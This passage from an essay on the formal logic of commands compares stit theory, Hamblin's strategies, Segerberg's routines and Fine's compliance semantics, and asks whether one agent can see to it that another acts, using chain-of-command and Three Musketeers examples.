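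A better reply concerns orders given after the door is locked. If α knows about the lock and phones at half past eleven to order β to be at home at noon, the order is absurd. The stit view can explain this by saying that β can no longer see to it. The other side can say that it is merely pointless to order what is bound to happen. Suppose instead that α doesn't know about the lock and needs somebody in the house to sign for a parcel. If β replies that the door won't open, α will be relieved. It would be strange for α to conclude that β was now unable to do as ordered.

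The stit analysis gives the most plausible verdict when the order is meant as a curfew, but the state-of-affairs view already allows for some orders with agentive contents.

### Orders that name no one, or someone else

A lord says to the guards in his castle yard, "Let the gate be shut." The sentence names no agent, and its obvious content is that the gate is shut. The guards are responsible for that because looking after the gate is their job.

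A stit theorist could treat this as an order for the guards, as a group, to see to it that the gate is shut. If one guard's choice guarantees that the gate is shut, the group's choice guarantees it too, because the overlap of the guards' choices contains only histories that this guard's choice allows. Two guards can also see to it together when the gate is too heavy for either alone. Classing the order as a wish, like "Get well soon", is less promising. That might work for "Let there be peace", but guards who left the gate open could hardly be excused for taking the lord's order as a wish.

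This covers everything the guards might do, but not the case where a gust of wind blows the gate shut first. The guards have then not seen to it that the gate is shut, yet nobody would expect them to open it and shut it again. A stit theorist can say that the order lapsed without being satisfied, because there was nothing left for it to achieve. That is coherent, but the order was evidently meant to achieve a shut gate.

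Third-person orders raise a different problem. Suppose the lord tells his steward, β, "Henry is to shut the gate." The content is agentive, but the agent is Henry. This satisfies the restricted complement thesis as Belnap words it, since his wording doesn't specify whose agency the content must report. If it must be the addressee's, the order is for β to see to it that Henry sees to it that the gate is shut. Chellas protests that Belnap's theory makes "β sees to it that Henry sees to it that the gate is shut" false whenever β and Henry are different agents. A stit theorist might reply that the order is really for Henry and that β only carries the message, but the lord will blame β if Henry never hears of it. McNamara's analysis fits the case more easily, because on it β is obligated to be such that Henry shuts the gate, just as the parent is obligated to be such that the child does her homework.

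The stit theorist does much better with "One of you stay", said to β and γ. Suppose that each decides at the same moment whether to stay, and that "one" means at least one. The order's content is then true in three of the four possible outcomes. It is agentive in the pair, because their combined choice guarantees that someone stays in exactly those three outcomes. It isn't agentive in β, since it is true when only γ stays, or in γ, since it is true when only β stays. If "one" means exactly one, the content is still agentive in the pair and not in either individual, although neither of them can then guarantee it alone.

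Suppose that γ leaves first and can't come back. Then someone stays only if β does, so by McNamara's principle β is obligated to stay. (This extends his formal system slightly, because it has a single agent.) The stit theorist reaches the same conclusion, because the content has become agentive in β now that γ is gone.

If instead β and γ both walk out at the same moment, the two accounts differ again. On McNamara's account, each of them was obligated to be such that someone stayed, and each is potentially responsible for the empty room. On the stit account, the obligation was the pair's, and determining what β or γ individually did wrong requires a further rule.

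## The view that a command names a way of acting

The stit view and the state-of-affairs view disagree about agency, but both treat the content of an order as a sentence that a course of events can make true. On a third view, the content of α's order to β is an action, a procedure or a plan for β to carry out. Walking to the station is neither true nor false, but it seems to be exactly what α asks for by saying "Walk to the station."

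Suppose at nine β can walk to the station, cycle there or stay at home, and both walking and cycling are sure to get β there by ten. If Q is "β is at the station by ten", then β sees to it that Q by either walking or cycling. The formula [β stit: Q] suits the order "Get to the station by ten", but "Walk to the station" is a different order, which β disobeys by cycling. Horty and Pacuit (2017) observe in *Action Types in Stit Semantics* that the tradition behind stit concentrates on the state of affairs an agent sees to, not on the actions the agent performs in doing so.

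A stit logician can replace Q with "β walks to the station". This distinguishes the two orders, but only by leaving that sentence unanalyzed. Those who hold the third view want the theory to represent the walking itself.

### Going home and making it the case that one goes home

In 1977 Colin McGinn proposed to read "Go home" as "Make it the case that you go home." Mastop (2005), in *What can you do?*, objects that going home differs from making it the case that one goes home. It would be simpler to say that the addressee fulfils "Go home" by going home. Mastop adds that McGinn's form allows too much, because one can make it the case that James has a cat, but no imperative commands that state directly.

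The point about the cat is weak, because "See to it that James has a cat" is an ordinary English imperative. The first objection is harder to assess. A stit logician holds that "β goes home" and "β sees to it that β goes home" are true at the same moments on the same histories. On that view, any difference between them must be finer than a difference in truth conditions.

Mastop thinks that declarative sentences describe events as an observer would, while imperatives present an action from the point of view of the person who is to perform it. Belnap also held that the content of imperatives is fundamentally different, and in 1990 he gave the name "Declarative Fallacy" to the assumption that every sentence has the kind of content that declaratives have. But Mastop thinks that stit does not meet Belnap's own challenge. This is understandable, since "β sees to it that Q" is itself a declarative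 sentence.

Hector-Neri Castañeda had similarly distinguished propositions from "practitions", his term for the contents of orders and intentions. Belnap complains that one cannot construct a practition from an arbitrary sentence, which makes practitions useless as a foundation for a modal logic of agency. Anyone who thinks orders are about doing things may see that restriction as an advantage.

### Deeds, happenings and strategies

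Charles Hamblin's *Imperatives* (1987) has room for both states and actions. Reed and Norman (2007), in *A Formal Characterisation of Hamblin's Action-State Semantics*, summarise and formalise his theory. A world, for Hamblin, is a series of states connected by events. The events are deeds, which particular agents perform, and happenings, which are everything else that occurs. β's being at home is a state, β's walking down the road is a deed, and a shower of rain on the way is a happening. At each time a world has one state, one big happening that gathers up all the small ones before the next state, and one deed for each agent:

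W = (S × H × D^X)^T

Here W is the set of worlds, S the states, H the happenings, D the deeds, X the agents and T the times. D^X contains every way of assigning a deed to each agent. Hamblin acknowledged that this framework was lavish and that states alone or events alone would be enough for some purposes, but he thought neither would be adequate for imperatives.

Hamblin also distinguishes two ways of satisfying an order. An order is *extensionally* satisfied in any world where what was ordered comes about, so "Shut the door" is extensionally satisfied in any world where the door is shut. *Wholehearted* satisfaction depends on how the addressee carries out the order.

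A strategy assigns a deed to every possible history up to the present or any later time. (Hamblin's histories stop at a given time, whereas a stit history runs to the end.) It therefore settles what β is to do next, whatever has happened so far. If i is an order, a strategy q is an i-strategy for β when following it ensures that i is extensionally satisfied:

W_strat(β, q) ⊆ W_i

The left side contains the worlds in which β does the deeds that q specifies, and the right side contains those in which i is satisfied. Nobody plans every deed to the end of time, so Hamblin lets β adopt a *partial* i-strategy, which is a set of i-strategies among which β has not yet chosen. β wholeheartedly satisfies i if, at every time from the order onwards, β has a partial i-strategy and does one of the deeds it allows.

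At nine, β may not have decided whether to walk to the station along the river or through the park. β's partial strategy includes both routes until β reaches the park gate and drops one. If the river path is flooded, β can change plans. But β cannot forget about the station at a quarter past nine, wander about, and end up there by chance, because that would satisfy the order only extensionally.

Hamblin's distinction between wholehearted and extensional satisfaction separates two cases that the content of the order alone could not, when β is ordered to be at home at noon and γ has locked the door. If β reads all morning, meaning to stay in, β has a strategy for being at home and keeps to it, and so satisfies the order wholeheartedly. If β spends half an hour trying to break down the door, β satisfies the order only extensionally.

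The second verdict depends on what "has" means. If the door cannot give way, everything β can do ends with β at home, so even hammering on the door is part of some i-strategy. β's fault is having planned to go out, but Reed and Norman do not define what it is to have a plan.

Another of their examples is "Make sure the report's on my desk tomorrow morning!" They say that if someone else completes the report without the addressee's knowledge, the addressee has not fulfilled the order. Their definition doesn't always give that result. Suppose β plans to write the report in the evening and spends the afternoon on other work. Meanwhile, γ writes the report and leaves it on the desk. β has had a suitable strategy throughout and has kept to it, and the report is on the desk, so by their definition β has wholeheartedly satisfied the order despite writing none of the report. α may have no complaint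 against β, but it seems better to say that β was faithful to the order than that β carried it out.

Reed and Norman also contrast Hamblin with achievement stit, which they take to depend only on the choice immediately before the result. This is unfair to Belnap, whose ten-minute runner succeeds through a whole chain of choices. Hamblin and Belnap actually differ over the role of the runner's plans. Suppose a coach orders a ten-minute mile, and the runner finishes in exactly ten minutes without aiming to. The runner has seen to it in Belnap's sense, but has not satisfied the order wholeheartedly in Hamblin's sense.

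### Routines

The Swedish logician Krister Segerberg took computer programs as his model. Computer scientists, including Vaughan Pratt, had developed dynamic logic to reason about what programs do. It has formulas to describe states and separate terms to name programs. If π is a program, the formula [π]Q means that Q holds after every completed run of π. Programs can also be combined. The program π;ρ runs π and then ρ, and π ∪ ρ runs one or the other.

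Segerberg calls the human counterpart of a program a routine. In an example that Reed and Norman quote from his 1989 paper, John eats an apple by selecting and running a routine that ends with his having eaten it. An order to eat the apple can then have such a routine as its content, and β obeys the order by running the routine. Barker (2012) similarly uses dynamic logic in linguistics and argues that the semantics of imperatives should include actions as objects, alongside the propositions that declaratives express.

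This approach suits drills, recipes and checklists. "Close the window, then lock the door" has the content π;ρ, and β disobeys by locking the door first, even though the window still ends up closed and the door locked. Once β has closed the window, only ρ remains of the command.

Yet the standard semantics of dynamic logic loses much of this. It treats a program as a set of pairs, each made up of a state in which the program can start and a state in which it can then end. If states record only where β is and what time it is, walking to the station by ten and cycling there by ten can connect exactly the same pairs. They then count as one action, and the semantics does not distinguish "Walk to the station" from "Cycle to the station". Likewise, closing the window and then locking the door can count as the same action as doing the two in reverse order.

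One obvious repair is to include in the final state the fact that β has just walked, but Hamblin regarded such facts as "pseudo-states" and wanted to do without them. The other is to treat a routine as a whole sequence of states from start to finish. This separates the two journeys, because β is on a bicycle in the middle of only one of them. The second repair seems better, although it makes a routine rather like a stretch of a history.

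Reed and Norman also object that Segerberg's 1989 logic derives all its terms for actions from descriptions of states, using a single operator for bringing something about. "Get to the station" fits this form easily. The nearest term for "Walk to the station" is "bringing it about that one has walked to the station", which again identifies an action by its result.

### Complying and contravening

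"Don't walk to the station" is awkward for a theory of routines, because there is no particular routine of not walking. Kit Fine's series of papers "Compliance and Command" avoids the difficulty by giving each imperative two sets of actions, those that comply with it and those that contravene it. Negation swaps the two sets. β's walking to the station complies with "Walk to the station" and contravenes "Don't walk to the station."

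Compliance on this view is exact, meaning that every part of the action must be relevant to the order. If α orders β to walk to the station and β whistles on the way, the walking complies exactly, but the combination of walking and whistling does not. Exact compliance with "Walk to the station and buy a ticket" requires an action with two parts, one for each half of the order. A choice in stit logic has no such parts. If β's choice leaves open only histories on which β walks and whistles, the choice guarantees both, and nothing in it shows which one α wanted.

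Fine uses these actions to compare the contents of orders. In the third part of the series, *Compliance and Command III*, one imperative contains another if it joins that imperative to something further with "and", so "Walk to the station and buy a ticket" contains "Walk to the station". Karpov's orders in deliberative stit do not divide in this way. The third part deals mainly with conditional imperatives, such as "If it rains, take a taxi", and Fine examines when two of them have the same content on logical grounds alone. He leaves the inference from "It is raining" and this order to "Take a taxi" for the fourth and last part.

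Having two sets of actions also helps with the clerk who never finds the forbidden safe. None of the clerk's actions contravenes the rule, so Fine can say the clerk has not broken it without showing that the clerk refrained from anything. But to show that the clerk *complied*, Fine would still need an action by the clerk that complies with the rule, and it isn't obvious what that action would be.

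Fine takes actions and their parts as given, much as Hamblin takes deeds as given. Under Fine's theory, walking to the station complies with the order, but the theory cannot explain what makes a particular stretch of behaviour a walk to the station.

### Action types

Horty and Pacuit add actions to stit logic without giving up the tree of histories. In plain stit, β's choice to walk this morning and β's choice to walk tomorrow morning are two sets of histories, and nothing marks them as choices of the same kind. Horty and Pacuit introduce action types, general kinds of action that particular choices can exemplify. Both of β's choices to walk can then belong to the type "walk", and β's choice to cycle belongs to another type.

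This suggests that β satisfies the order "Walk" at a moment m on a history h if β's choice containing h is of the type "walk". Cycling then fails to satisfy the order, even if it gets β to the same place at the same time. To satisfy "Walk to work every day this week", β must make five choices of the same type at five different moments, even if the mornings differ in other ways.

Horty and Pacuit introduce types to define what an agent can knowingly do, not for this purpose. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, treat their puzzles about knowledge without using types. *Doing without action types* (2021) presents a standard stit logic with knowledge that can simulate the type-based accounts of ability. These results weaken the case for types in the theory of knowledge and ability. They have less bearing on orders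 like "Walk", where β may know how to guarantee the result and still bring it about in the wrong way.

### A program inside the complement

Belnap has a short answer to anyone who wants programs or routines as the contents of orders: put the program in the complement. An agent can see to it that a car's starter engages and passes through its various stages, or "that a certain recursive program runs". He thinks it arguable that dynamic logic is no more relevant to agency than any other discipline that supplies complements for "sees to it that". He admits that he is far from familiar with the literature and that many people find his claim implausible. (He once asked a well-known computer scientist, after a lecture on parallel processing, whether the words "actor" and "agent" had been anything but an idle metaphor. The computer scientist was aghast that he needed to ask.)

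We can test this answer with an order that includes a detailed procedure. Suppose α tells β, "Copy the ledger by hand, and check each page against the original before you start the next."

The complement can't be just that an accurate handwritten copy exists. If β copies all two hundred pages without checking any and happens to make no mistakes, the result is the same copy, but β has disobeyed. It also isn't enough that the procedure is carried out, since γ might do all the copying and checking. Reed and Norman's notation illustrates this second point. They use one operator for being responsible for a state of affairs and another for being responsible for the performance of an action, and in the second case they include the performer in the action if it matters who that is. *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed 2009) uses the same notation. The stit theorist can borrow the idea and take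 the complement to be "β carries out the copying procedure".

This complement gives the right results. A history includes everything that happens along the way, so checked and unchecked copying lie on different histories even when the finished copies are identical. Stit does better here than a logic in which programs are pairs of states. In achievement stit, the choice to check the last page is also a witness for β's success, because by then the rest of the work is settled and β could still have skipped that check.

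Stit can express an order that specifies manner. But "β carries out the copying procedure" already reports something β does, and by Belnap and Perloff's paraphrase test it is equivalent to "β sees to it that β carries out the copying procedure." Everything peculiar to this order, such as the handwriting and the sequence of steps, is inside the complement of "sees to it that," which stit does not analyze. A dynamic logic with whole sequences of states explains why a β who has obeyed must have checked the first page before copying the second, but stit alone does not. The two theories could be combined, with dynamic logic describing the procedure and stit expressing that β was the one who carried it out. Belnap suggests that Segerberg's work might be a useful link between the study of actions as things and the modal logic of agency.

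Hamblin's strategies are harder to fit into a complement. Suppose a fire alarm stops β at page one hundred and the ledger burns. "β carries out the copying procedure" never becomes true, but until the alarm β was doing as α ordered. Hamblin can say this because β had a strategy for copying the whole ledger and was keeping to it. A stit theorist can say that β saw to the copying and checking of a hundred pages, but that would also be true of a β who had meant all along to stop there. The two differ only in what they planned to do next, and those plans are not part of the procedure α ordered.

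The action view also has trouble with orders that don't specify how to act. "Get to the station by ten" names a result and leaves the method to β. If its content has to be a way of acting, it must be an enormous choice between routines, such as walking by the river or through the park, cycling, taking a taxi, and methods that neither α nor β has thought of. These routines have only one thing in common, which is that each ends with β at the station by ten.

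## Whether one agent can see to it that another acts

"See to it that the report is sent" leaves the method to β, and the easiest method is often to have γ send it. If β manages that, it is natural to say that β saw to it that γ sent the report, and to conclude that β saw to it that the report was sent. Chellas states the step from the first claim to the second as a general principle, which he calls Q. With A for the complement, since Q now names the principle, it reads:

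[β stit: [γ stit: A]] → [β stit: A]

Chellas describes Q as a kind of principle of responsibility and links it to the legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, "who acts through another acts himself". If β sees to it that γ sees to it that A, then Q implies that β sees to it that A. This doesn't excuse γ, who also sees to it that A, because nobody can see to something false.

Q holds for the operator Chellas proposed in 1969. If γ sees to it that A, then A is true, and on that theory whoever sees to something also sees to its consequences. So if β sees to it that γ sees to it that A, β also sees to it that A. Q holds in Belnap and Perloff's theory too, but there the "if" part is never true when β and γ are different agents, and Chellas was disappointed that Q held for this reason.

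### Choosing for someone else

The proof is shortest for deliberative stit. Suppose that at some moment β sees to it that γ sees to it that A.

1. By the positive condition, γ sees to it that A on every history in the choice β makes. Call this choice K.
2. By the negative condition, there is a history through the same moment on which γ does not see to it that A. Call the choice γ makes on that history L.
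3. Whether γ sees to it that A depends only on which choice γ makes. So γ does not see to it that A on any history in L.
4. By independence, K and L share a history. On that history γ sees to it that A, because it is in K, and does not see to it that A, because it is in L. This is a contradiction.

The four-history example, in which β and γ each decide at nine whether to send the report, shows the same thing. On h1 and h3, γ sees to it that the report is sent. For β to see to it that γ does this, one of β's choices would have to contain no other histories. But sending the report leaves h2 open, and not sending it leaves h4 open, and γ doesn't send the report on either. Nor can β see to it, by a choice at nine, that γ does not send the report, because each of β's choices also leaves open a history on which γ sends it.

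*In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff 1993) illustrates independence with an image credited to von Neumann. The possible outcomes form a grid with an outcome in every square. One agent, β, picks the row, and the other, γ, picks the column. For β to see to it that γ acts would be like picking the column by picking a row. *Inquisitive Action Logic* (2026), which is not a stit logic, starts from a similar division of control and treats determining as a relation between an agent and a question. In its example, Bob picks the colour of something Alice is moulding, without looking at what she makes. He can settle what colour it will be without settling what it is.

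Chellas stit has no negative condition, so there the nested sentence can be true, but only of what is already settled:

[β cstit: [γ cstit: A]] ↔ □A

If A is settled, every choice guarantees it, so β sees to it that γ sees to it that A. Conversely, suppose that γ's choice guarantees A on every history in β's choice. By independence, each of γ's choices shares a history with β's choice, so each of γ's choices guarantees A. Since γ's choices together contain every history, A is settled. (In EASSS's slides, deriving this second half from the standard axioms is an exercise, and the lecturer admits to not knowing the solution.) On this reading, β can see to it that γ sees to it that β drafted the report yesterday, but not that γ sends it today.

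The result for deliberative stit requires two separate agents, so it doesn't apply to a group and one of its members. On h1, β and γ together see to it that γ sends the report, because their joint choice leaves only h1 open and γ does not send it on h2. An office can therefore see to it that one of its staff acts, provided that person's choice counts as part of the office's choice.

Belnap and Perloff, who take their examples from *The Three Musketeers*, use the same structure for an order to two servants, Planchet and Fourreau, that one of them see to it that a man called Brisement has a proper burial. The obligation falls on the pair, but one of them is supposed to carry it out alone. This differs from obligating the pair to see to the burial together, and from obligating one servant or the other.

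### When the order comes first

People usually give an order before anyone carries it out, and independence applies only to simultaneous choices. So β might be able to choose at nine to make γ send the report at ten. Achievement stit can express this, because whether it holds at a later moment depends on earlier choices.

Chellas proves that Q holds for achievement stit by considering the possible timings. He can't reuse the one-step proof, because someone who sees to something in this sense need not see to its consequences. Suppose it is true at noon that β saw to it that γ saw to it that the report was sent. Suppose also that β's witness, the moment of the choice that guaranteed this, is nine o'clock.

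- If γ's witness is ten o'clock, γ chose too late. β's choice at nine had already guaranteed that γ would see to the sending, and therefore that the report would be sent. By ten there was no history left on which it was not sent, so γ could not meet the negative condition.
- If γ's witness is eight o'clock, β chose too late. γ's choice had already guaranteed that the report would be sent, so by nine it was settled that γ would have seen to it. β could not meet the negative condition.
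- If both chose at nine, β's choice guaranteed that the report would be sent, and γ's negative condition supplies a history on which it is not sent. So β saw to it that the report was sent, as Q says.

This proves Q without assuming independence. If we assume independence, the third case is also impossible, for the reason already given, so Q is true only because its "if" part is never true. Belnap pointed this out to Chellas in a letter of October 1990.

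Chellas calls this "an astonishing result, and disturbing". He asks why one agent should not be able to see to it that another sees to something, for example in a chain of command. Suppose a colonel tells a captain to have a sergeant open the gate, and the sergeant opens it. It would be odd to deny that the captain saw to it that the sergeant opened the gate. Chellas concludes that independence is doubtful, though he says the negative condition is also partly responsible for the result.

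In a chain of command, however, the negative condition is enough for the result, because the captain gives the order before the sergeant acts. This is the case in which γ chooses at ten, and Chellas's own proof rules it out without assuming independence. If the captain's choice had guaranteed that the sergeant would open the gate, the sergeant would have had no alternative by the time they came to choose, so opening the gate would not have been their doing.

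Dropping the negative condition makes the nested sentence true in some of these cases, but for the wrong reason. Suppose that at nine β sets an unstoppable timer to send the report. By ten it is settled that the report will be sent, so on Chellas stit everyone, including γ, sees to it that the report will be sent. β has therefore guaranteed at nine that γ would see to this at ten, even though γ may be asleep.

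Belnap and Perloff agree with Chellas that ordinary sentences like "The captain saw to it that the sergeant opened the gate" can be true, but they deny that a stit directly inside another stit is the right way to write them. Preventing someone from acting is different, because the formula for it, [β stit: ¬[γ stit: A]], is consistent when β chooses first. For example, when Count de Wardes kidnaps Madame Bonacieux, he sees to it that she does not keep her rendezvous. Taking away someone's choices can stop them from acting but can't make them act. In an example from EASSS's slides, if Queequeg knocks Ishmael unconscious and drags him aboard the ship, Queequeg sees to it that Ishmael is aboard, but Ishmael has not chosen to go.

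### Giving up independence

Suppose we drop independence by making h2 impossible in the four-history example, so that β cannot send the report at nine unless γ sends it too. β's choices are now {h1} (send) and {h3, h4} (do not send), and γ's are {h1, h3} (send) and {h4} (do not send). If β sends the report, only h1 remains open, and γ also sends the report on h1, though not on h4. So β sees to it that γ sees to it that the report is sent.

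This repair keeps principle Q and provides cases to which it applies. On h1, β also sees to it that the report is sent. More generally, if β's choice guarantees that γ deliberatively sees to it that A, then β's choice also guarantees A, and γ's negative condition requires that A fail on some history through the same moment. β therefore meets both conditions for seeing to it that A. The argument does not use independence.

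But if γ chooses not to send the report, only h4 remains open, and β doesn't send it in h4 either. So γ sees to it that β refrains simply by not acting. The two agents now constrain each other, and nothing in the example makes β the superior and γ the subordinate.

Belnap and Perloff also defend independence directly. They consider an apparent counterexample in which Porthos can use some coins to repay a debt and Athos can use them to buy meals, but there are too few coins for both. They reply that if Porthos and Athos choose at exactly the same moment and Porthos can guarantee that the debt is repaid, then Athos cannot guarantee the meals, because he needs Porthos not to use the coins. They believe a real counterexample would be as peculiar as the quantum phenomenon associated with Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, in which distant and undetermined events are perfectly correlated.

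The reply about the coins seems right, and a defender of the chain of command has little reason to resist it, because dropping the independence assumption would not help in the captain's case, since the captain's order comes before the sergeant's action.

### Putting an obligation between the agents

When Queen Anne tells d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamond tags, she sees to it that he is obligated to retrieve them, according to Belnap and Perloff. She doesn't guarantee that he will. Belnap and Perloff hold that the point of an order is to create such an obligation, and they reject John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken's view that the point is to try to get people to do things.

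Karpov's formula for an act of ordering expresses this proposal exactly:

[α astit: O[β dstit: A]]

He first shows that the formula without O, [α astit: [β dstit: A]], is contradictory. For it to be true at a moment, β would have to see to it that A on every history through that moment. A would then hold on all of them, and β could not meet the negative condition, which requires a history on which A fails. This proof doesn't use independence either.

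Adding O removes the contradiction, because β then has to see to it that A only on the ideal histories. Suppose that at nine α either orders β to send the report or says nothing, and at ten β either sends it or doesn't. There are four possible histories:

- on g1 α gives the order and β sends the report;
- on g2 α gives the order and β does not send it;
- on g3 α says nothing and β sends it anyway;
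- on g4 α says nothing and β does not send it.

If α has given the order, only g1 is ideal. On g1, β sees to it that the report is sent, so at ten β ought to do so. If α has said nothing, g3 and g4 are both ideal, and β has no such obligation because β does not send the report on g4. So α's choice at nine guaranteed an obligation that would otherwise not have existed, and Karpov's formula is true at ten on both g1 and g2.

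On g2 β refrains from sending the report. The formula always allows this because of β's negative condition, so β can avoid fulfilling the obligation but not having it.

The outer operator has to be achievement stit. Deliberative stit would require β's obligation to hold on some histories through α's moment of choice and fail on others. But all histories through a moment share the same set of ideal histories, so an obligation holds on all of them or on none. α's order and β's obligation must therefore occur at separate moments.

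Karpov's formula covers one link in a chain of command. For a second link, we also need a way to talk about the next moment. With X for "at the next moment", the colonel's order becomes

[colonel astit: O[captain dstit: X O[sergeant dstit: the gate will be open]]]

This formula means that the colonel has seen to it that the captain ought to see to it that the sergeant will be obligated to open the gate. The formula is consistent, so we can express the chain of command without giving up independence. Each officer sees to it that the next person has an obligation, but leaves that person free to disobey.

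The corresponding version of Q fails. When α sees to it that β ought to act, α can't at that moment have seen to it that A. Achievement stit would require A to hold on every history through the moment, but β's freedom to refrain requires a history through it on which A fails.

The formula is also true whether or not β obeys. This fits "α ordered β to send the report", but not "α saw to it that β sent the report", which is false if β refused. Adding the condition that β sent the report still doesn't guarantee that β sent it because of the order, since β might have ignored α and sent it for some other reason.

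Karpov notes that the formula also becomes consistent if we put "it is possible that" between the agents instead of an obligation. But the formula then describes α making it possible for β to act, perhaps by unlocking β's account, which is not a good description of an order.

### Shaping what the other agent will choose

The Queen's order gives d'Artagnan an obligation. Cardinal Richelieu works differently, by forcing Monsieur Bonacieux to choose between agreeing to spy on his wife and returning to his cell. The Cardinal cannot see to it that Bonacieux agrees to spy, but he can see to it that Bonacieux does one or the other:

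[Cardinal stit: ([Bonacieux stit: he agrees to spy] ∨ [Bonacieux stit: he returns to his cell])]

Belnap and Perloff find it surprising that this formula is consistent, since it would be contradictory with either alternative alone. But the Cardinal leaves both alternatives open, so Bonacieux still acts whichever one he takes. The Cardinal is responsible for the choice Bonacieux faces, but the formula doesn't specify which alternative Bonacieux will choose.

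Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, use the other agent's preferences to try to fill this gap. They first prove, again without assuming independence, that one agent cannot see to it that another deliberatively sees to something at the next moment. They then define a weaker relation, influence.

In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. The second agent likes apples best and pears least. The first agent eats the apple. The second agent can still take either the banana or the pear, but only taking the banana is rational, meaning that it fits their preferences. So the first agent has influenced the second to eat the banana.

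In general, β influences γ to make A true when β sees to it that, at the next moment, γ will see to it that A if γ chooses rationally:

[β infl γ]A = [β cstit: X(γ chooses rationally → [γ dstit: A])]

The rationality condition prevents the contradiction, because γ can still make an irrational choice under which A does not hold. A superior can influence a subordinate in this way by adding a punishment or a reward. Lorini and Sartor quote Leibniz as saying that precepts backed by the power to punish and reward are among the causes of action.

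Principle Q doesn't hold for influence. If β influences γ to make A true, A is still avoidable when γ makes his choice, so in this logic β has not seen to it that A. In *Influence and Responsibility*, Lorini and Sartor (2015) introduce a separate notion of responsibility for causing another agent's violation, which they compare to an accomplice's. They can therefore hold the influencer responsible without Q.

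Under this definition, if the second agent perversely takes the pear, the first has still influenced them to eat the banana, because only what a rational agent would have chosen matters. This is odd, since in ordinary English "I influenced her to eat the banana" suggests that she ate it. A stronger version of influence excludes cases where β made no difference because a rational γ would have made A true whatever β did, but it does not exclude the case of the pear.

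Commands pose a further problem because influence has no essential connection with authority. A bribe can influence someone as effectively as an order, and an order that gives β no reason to obey is still an order. Lorini and Sartor acknowledge that rational and obligatory choices differ, and suggest combining their logic with a logic of obligation. The later journal article, *A STIT Logic for Reasoning About Social Influence* (2016), still defines influence by how one agent's choices affect another's rational choices.

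Chains of influence are also less reliable than chains of command might suggest. The colonel can influence the captain to influence the sergeant to open the gate, but if the captain irrationally does nothing, the sergeant may never have a reason to open it.

Belnap and Perloff also consider a version in which one agent guarantees only that another's action is highly probable. In their example, Kitty behaves provocatively so that d'Artagnan will seduce her. She can't guarantee that he will, but she can guarantee that he probably will. Something close to Q still holds. If γ will probably see to it that A, then A will probably be true, since seeing to it that A implies A. But if A would have been probable anyway, β has not seen to it that A is probable. This version also needs objective probabilities for particular future events, which Belnap and Perloff leave for another theory.

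Another possibility is to let β make a series of choices, which in strategic versions of stit can together guarantee an outcome. Suppose β asks γ at nine to send the report, and plans to check at eleven and send it if γ has not. If nothing can stop β at eleven, this strategy guarantees that the report is sent by noon. β can therefore see to that result even on a history where γ sends the report.

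But the strategy doesn't guarantee that γ sends the report. At ten, γ can still choose not to send it, and β's plan allows for that. A longer strategy doesn't change this as long as γ has a real choice at the moment of sending.

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) uses causal models and games, rather than stit, to connect causes and strategies. It shows when a group of agents could have guaranteed the opposite result if everyone else behaved as the causal model specifies. This assumption makes it easier for one agent to cause another's action. If γ always sends the report when asked in the model, β can cause γ to send it by asking. In stit, the histories on which γ refuses also count, even if γ never would refuse. The causal approach may describe a well-drilled army better, but only because it assumes the obedience that the chain of command was supposed to produce.

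### Bringing it about through someone else

A more radical repair is to replace "sees to it that" with "brings it about that" and drop the requirement that an agent's choice guarantee the result whatever others do. In the resulting logics, β can bring it about that γ brings it about that A.

In Ingmar Pörn's 1970 version, as EASSS's slides present it, β brings it about that A if A holds in every hypothetical situation where β does at least as much as β actually does, and fails in at least one situation where β does the opposite of everything β actually does. The definition does not require γ to be free to refuse in the first group of situations, so the nested sentence is consistent. The slides also quote Terence Horgan, who found the idea of doing "the opposite" of everything one does barely intelligible without further explanation, and Segerberg, who thought the intuitive meaning of the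 semantics was unclear.

Q can fail on Pörn's definition. Suppose γ sends the report only because β asks, but a timer would have sent it if β had done the opposite. Then β brings it about that γ brings it about that the report is sent, but β does not bring it about that the report is sent, because it would have been sent anyway. This can't happen in deliberative stit, because γ's negative condition requires a history on which the report is not sent, and that history also satisfies β's negative condition.

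Dag Elgesem's 1993 semantics starts from an agent's abilities and goals. For each agent, world w and possible goal, a function picks out the worlds where the agent uses the ability they have in w to bring about that goal. The agent brings about the goal in w if w is one of those worlds. The core principles are that whatever an agent brings about is true, that nobody brings about a logical truth, that an agent who brings about each of two things brings about both together, and that logically equivalent descriptions are interchangeable. Q doesn't follow from these principles.

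A small example with three worlds shows that Q does not follow from the core principles. In the first world γ sends the report, in the second a timer sends it, and in the third it is not sent. In the first world, γ brings it about that the report is sent, and β brings it about only that γ does so. All the core principles hold, but β has not brought it about that the report is sent. Adding Q as a further principle rules out this example. EASSS's slides list Q as one of several optional principles on which logicians disagree.

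There is a good reason not to add Q for direct action. If γ presses "send" at β's request, β has not directly sent the report. Filipe Santos, Andrew Jones and José Carmo accordingly distinguished acting directly from ensuring a result, possibly through others. Q is much more plausible for ensuring. If ensuring a result includes getting others to ensure it, then β ensures A by ensuring that γ ensures A.

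The drawback of this repair is that it gives less information about how β's action leads to γ's. Lorini and Sartor object that the earlier "brings it about" logics cannot represent time, which matters because influence comes before the action it influences. They also think the nested sentence should be contradictory, as it is in stit, because an agent cannot be credited with a result that could not have failed to occur.

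But these simpler logics are easier to reason with. According to EASSS's slides, a computer can decide whether a formula about individual agents is valid using memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length. For deliberative stit, this problem belongs to a class believed to be much harder, and some strategic versions for groups are undecidable. *A computationally grounded logic of seeing-to-it-that*, which lists influence among the applications of stit, also reports that reasoning in stit has turned out to be hard.

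An indirect operator also allows a less demanding reading of "See to it that the report is sent". If the order requires β only to ensure the result, directly or through others, then β need not control γ's choice. But the core principles don't distinguish cases where β ensured that γ sent the report from cases where β only hoped γ would.

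## Whether an order carried out through others is obeyed

If ensuring a result includes getting others to ensure it, β can carry out some orders without doing the work. Which orders those are depends on what α asked for. Suppose α wants a report by noon and gives β one of these orders:

1. "Write the report yourself."
2. "Write the report."
3. "See to it that the report is written."

β passes the job to γ, who writes a good report in time.

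### One report, three orders

β has disobeyed the first order. Its complement is that β personally writes the report, and nothing γ writes can make that true.

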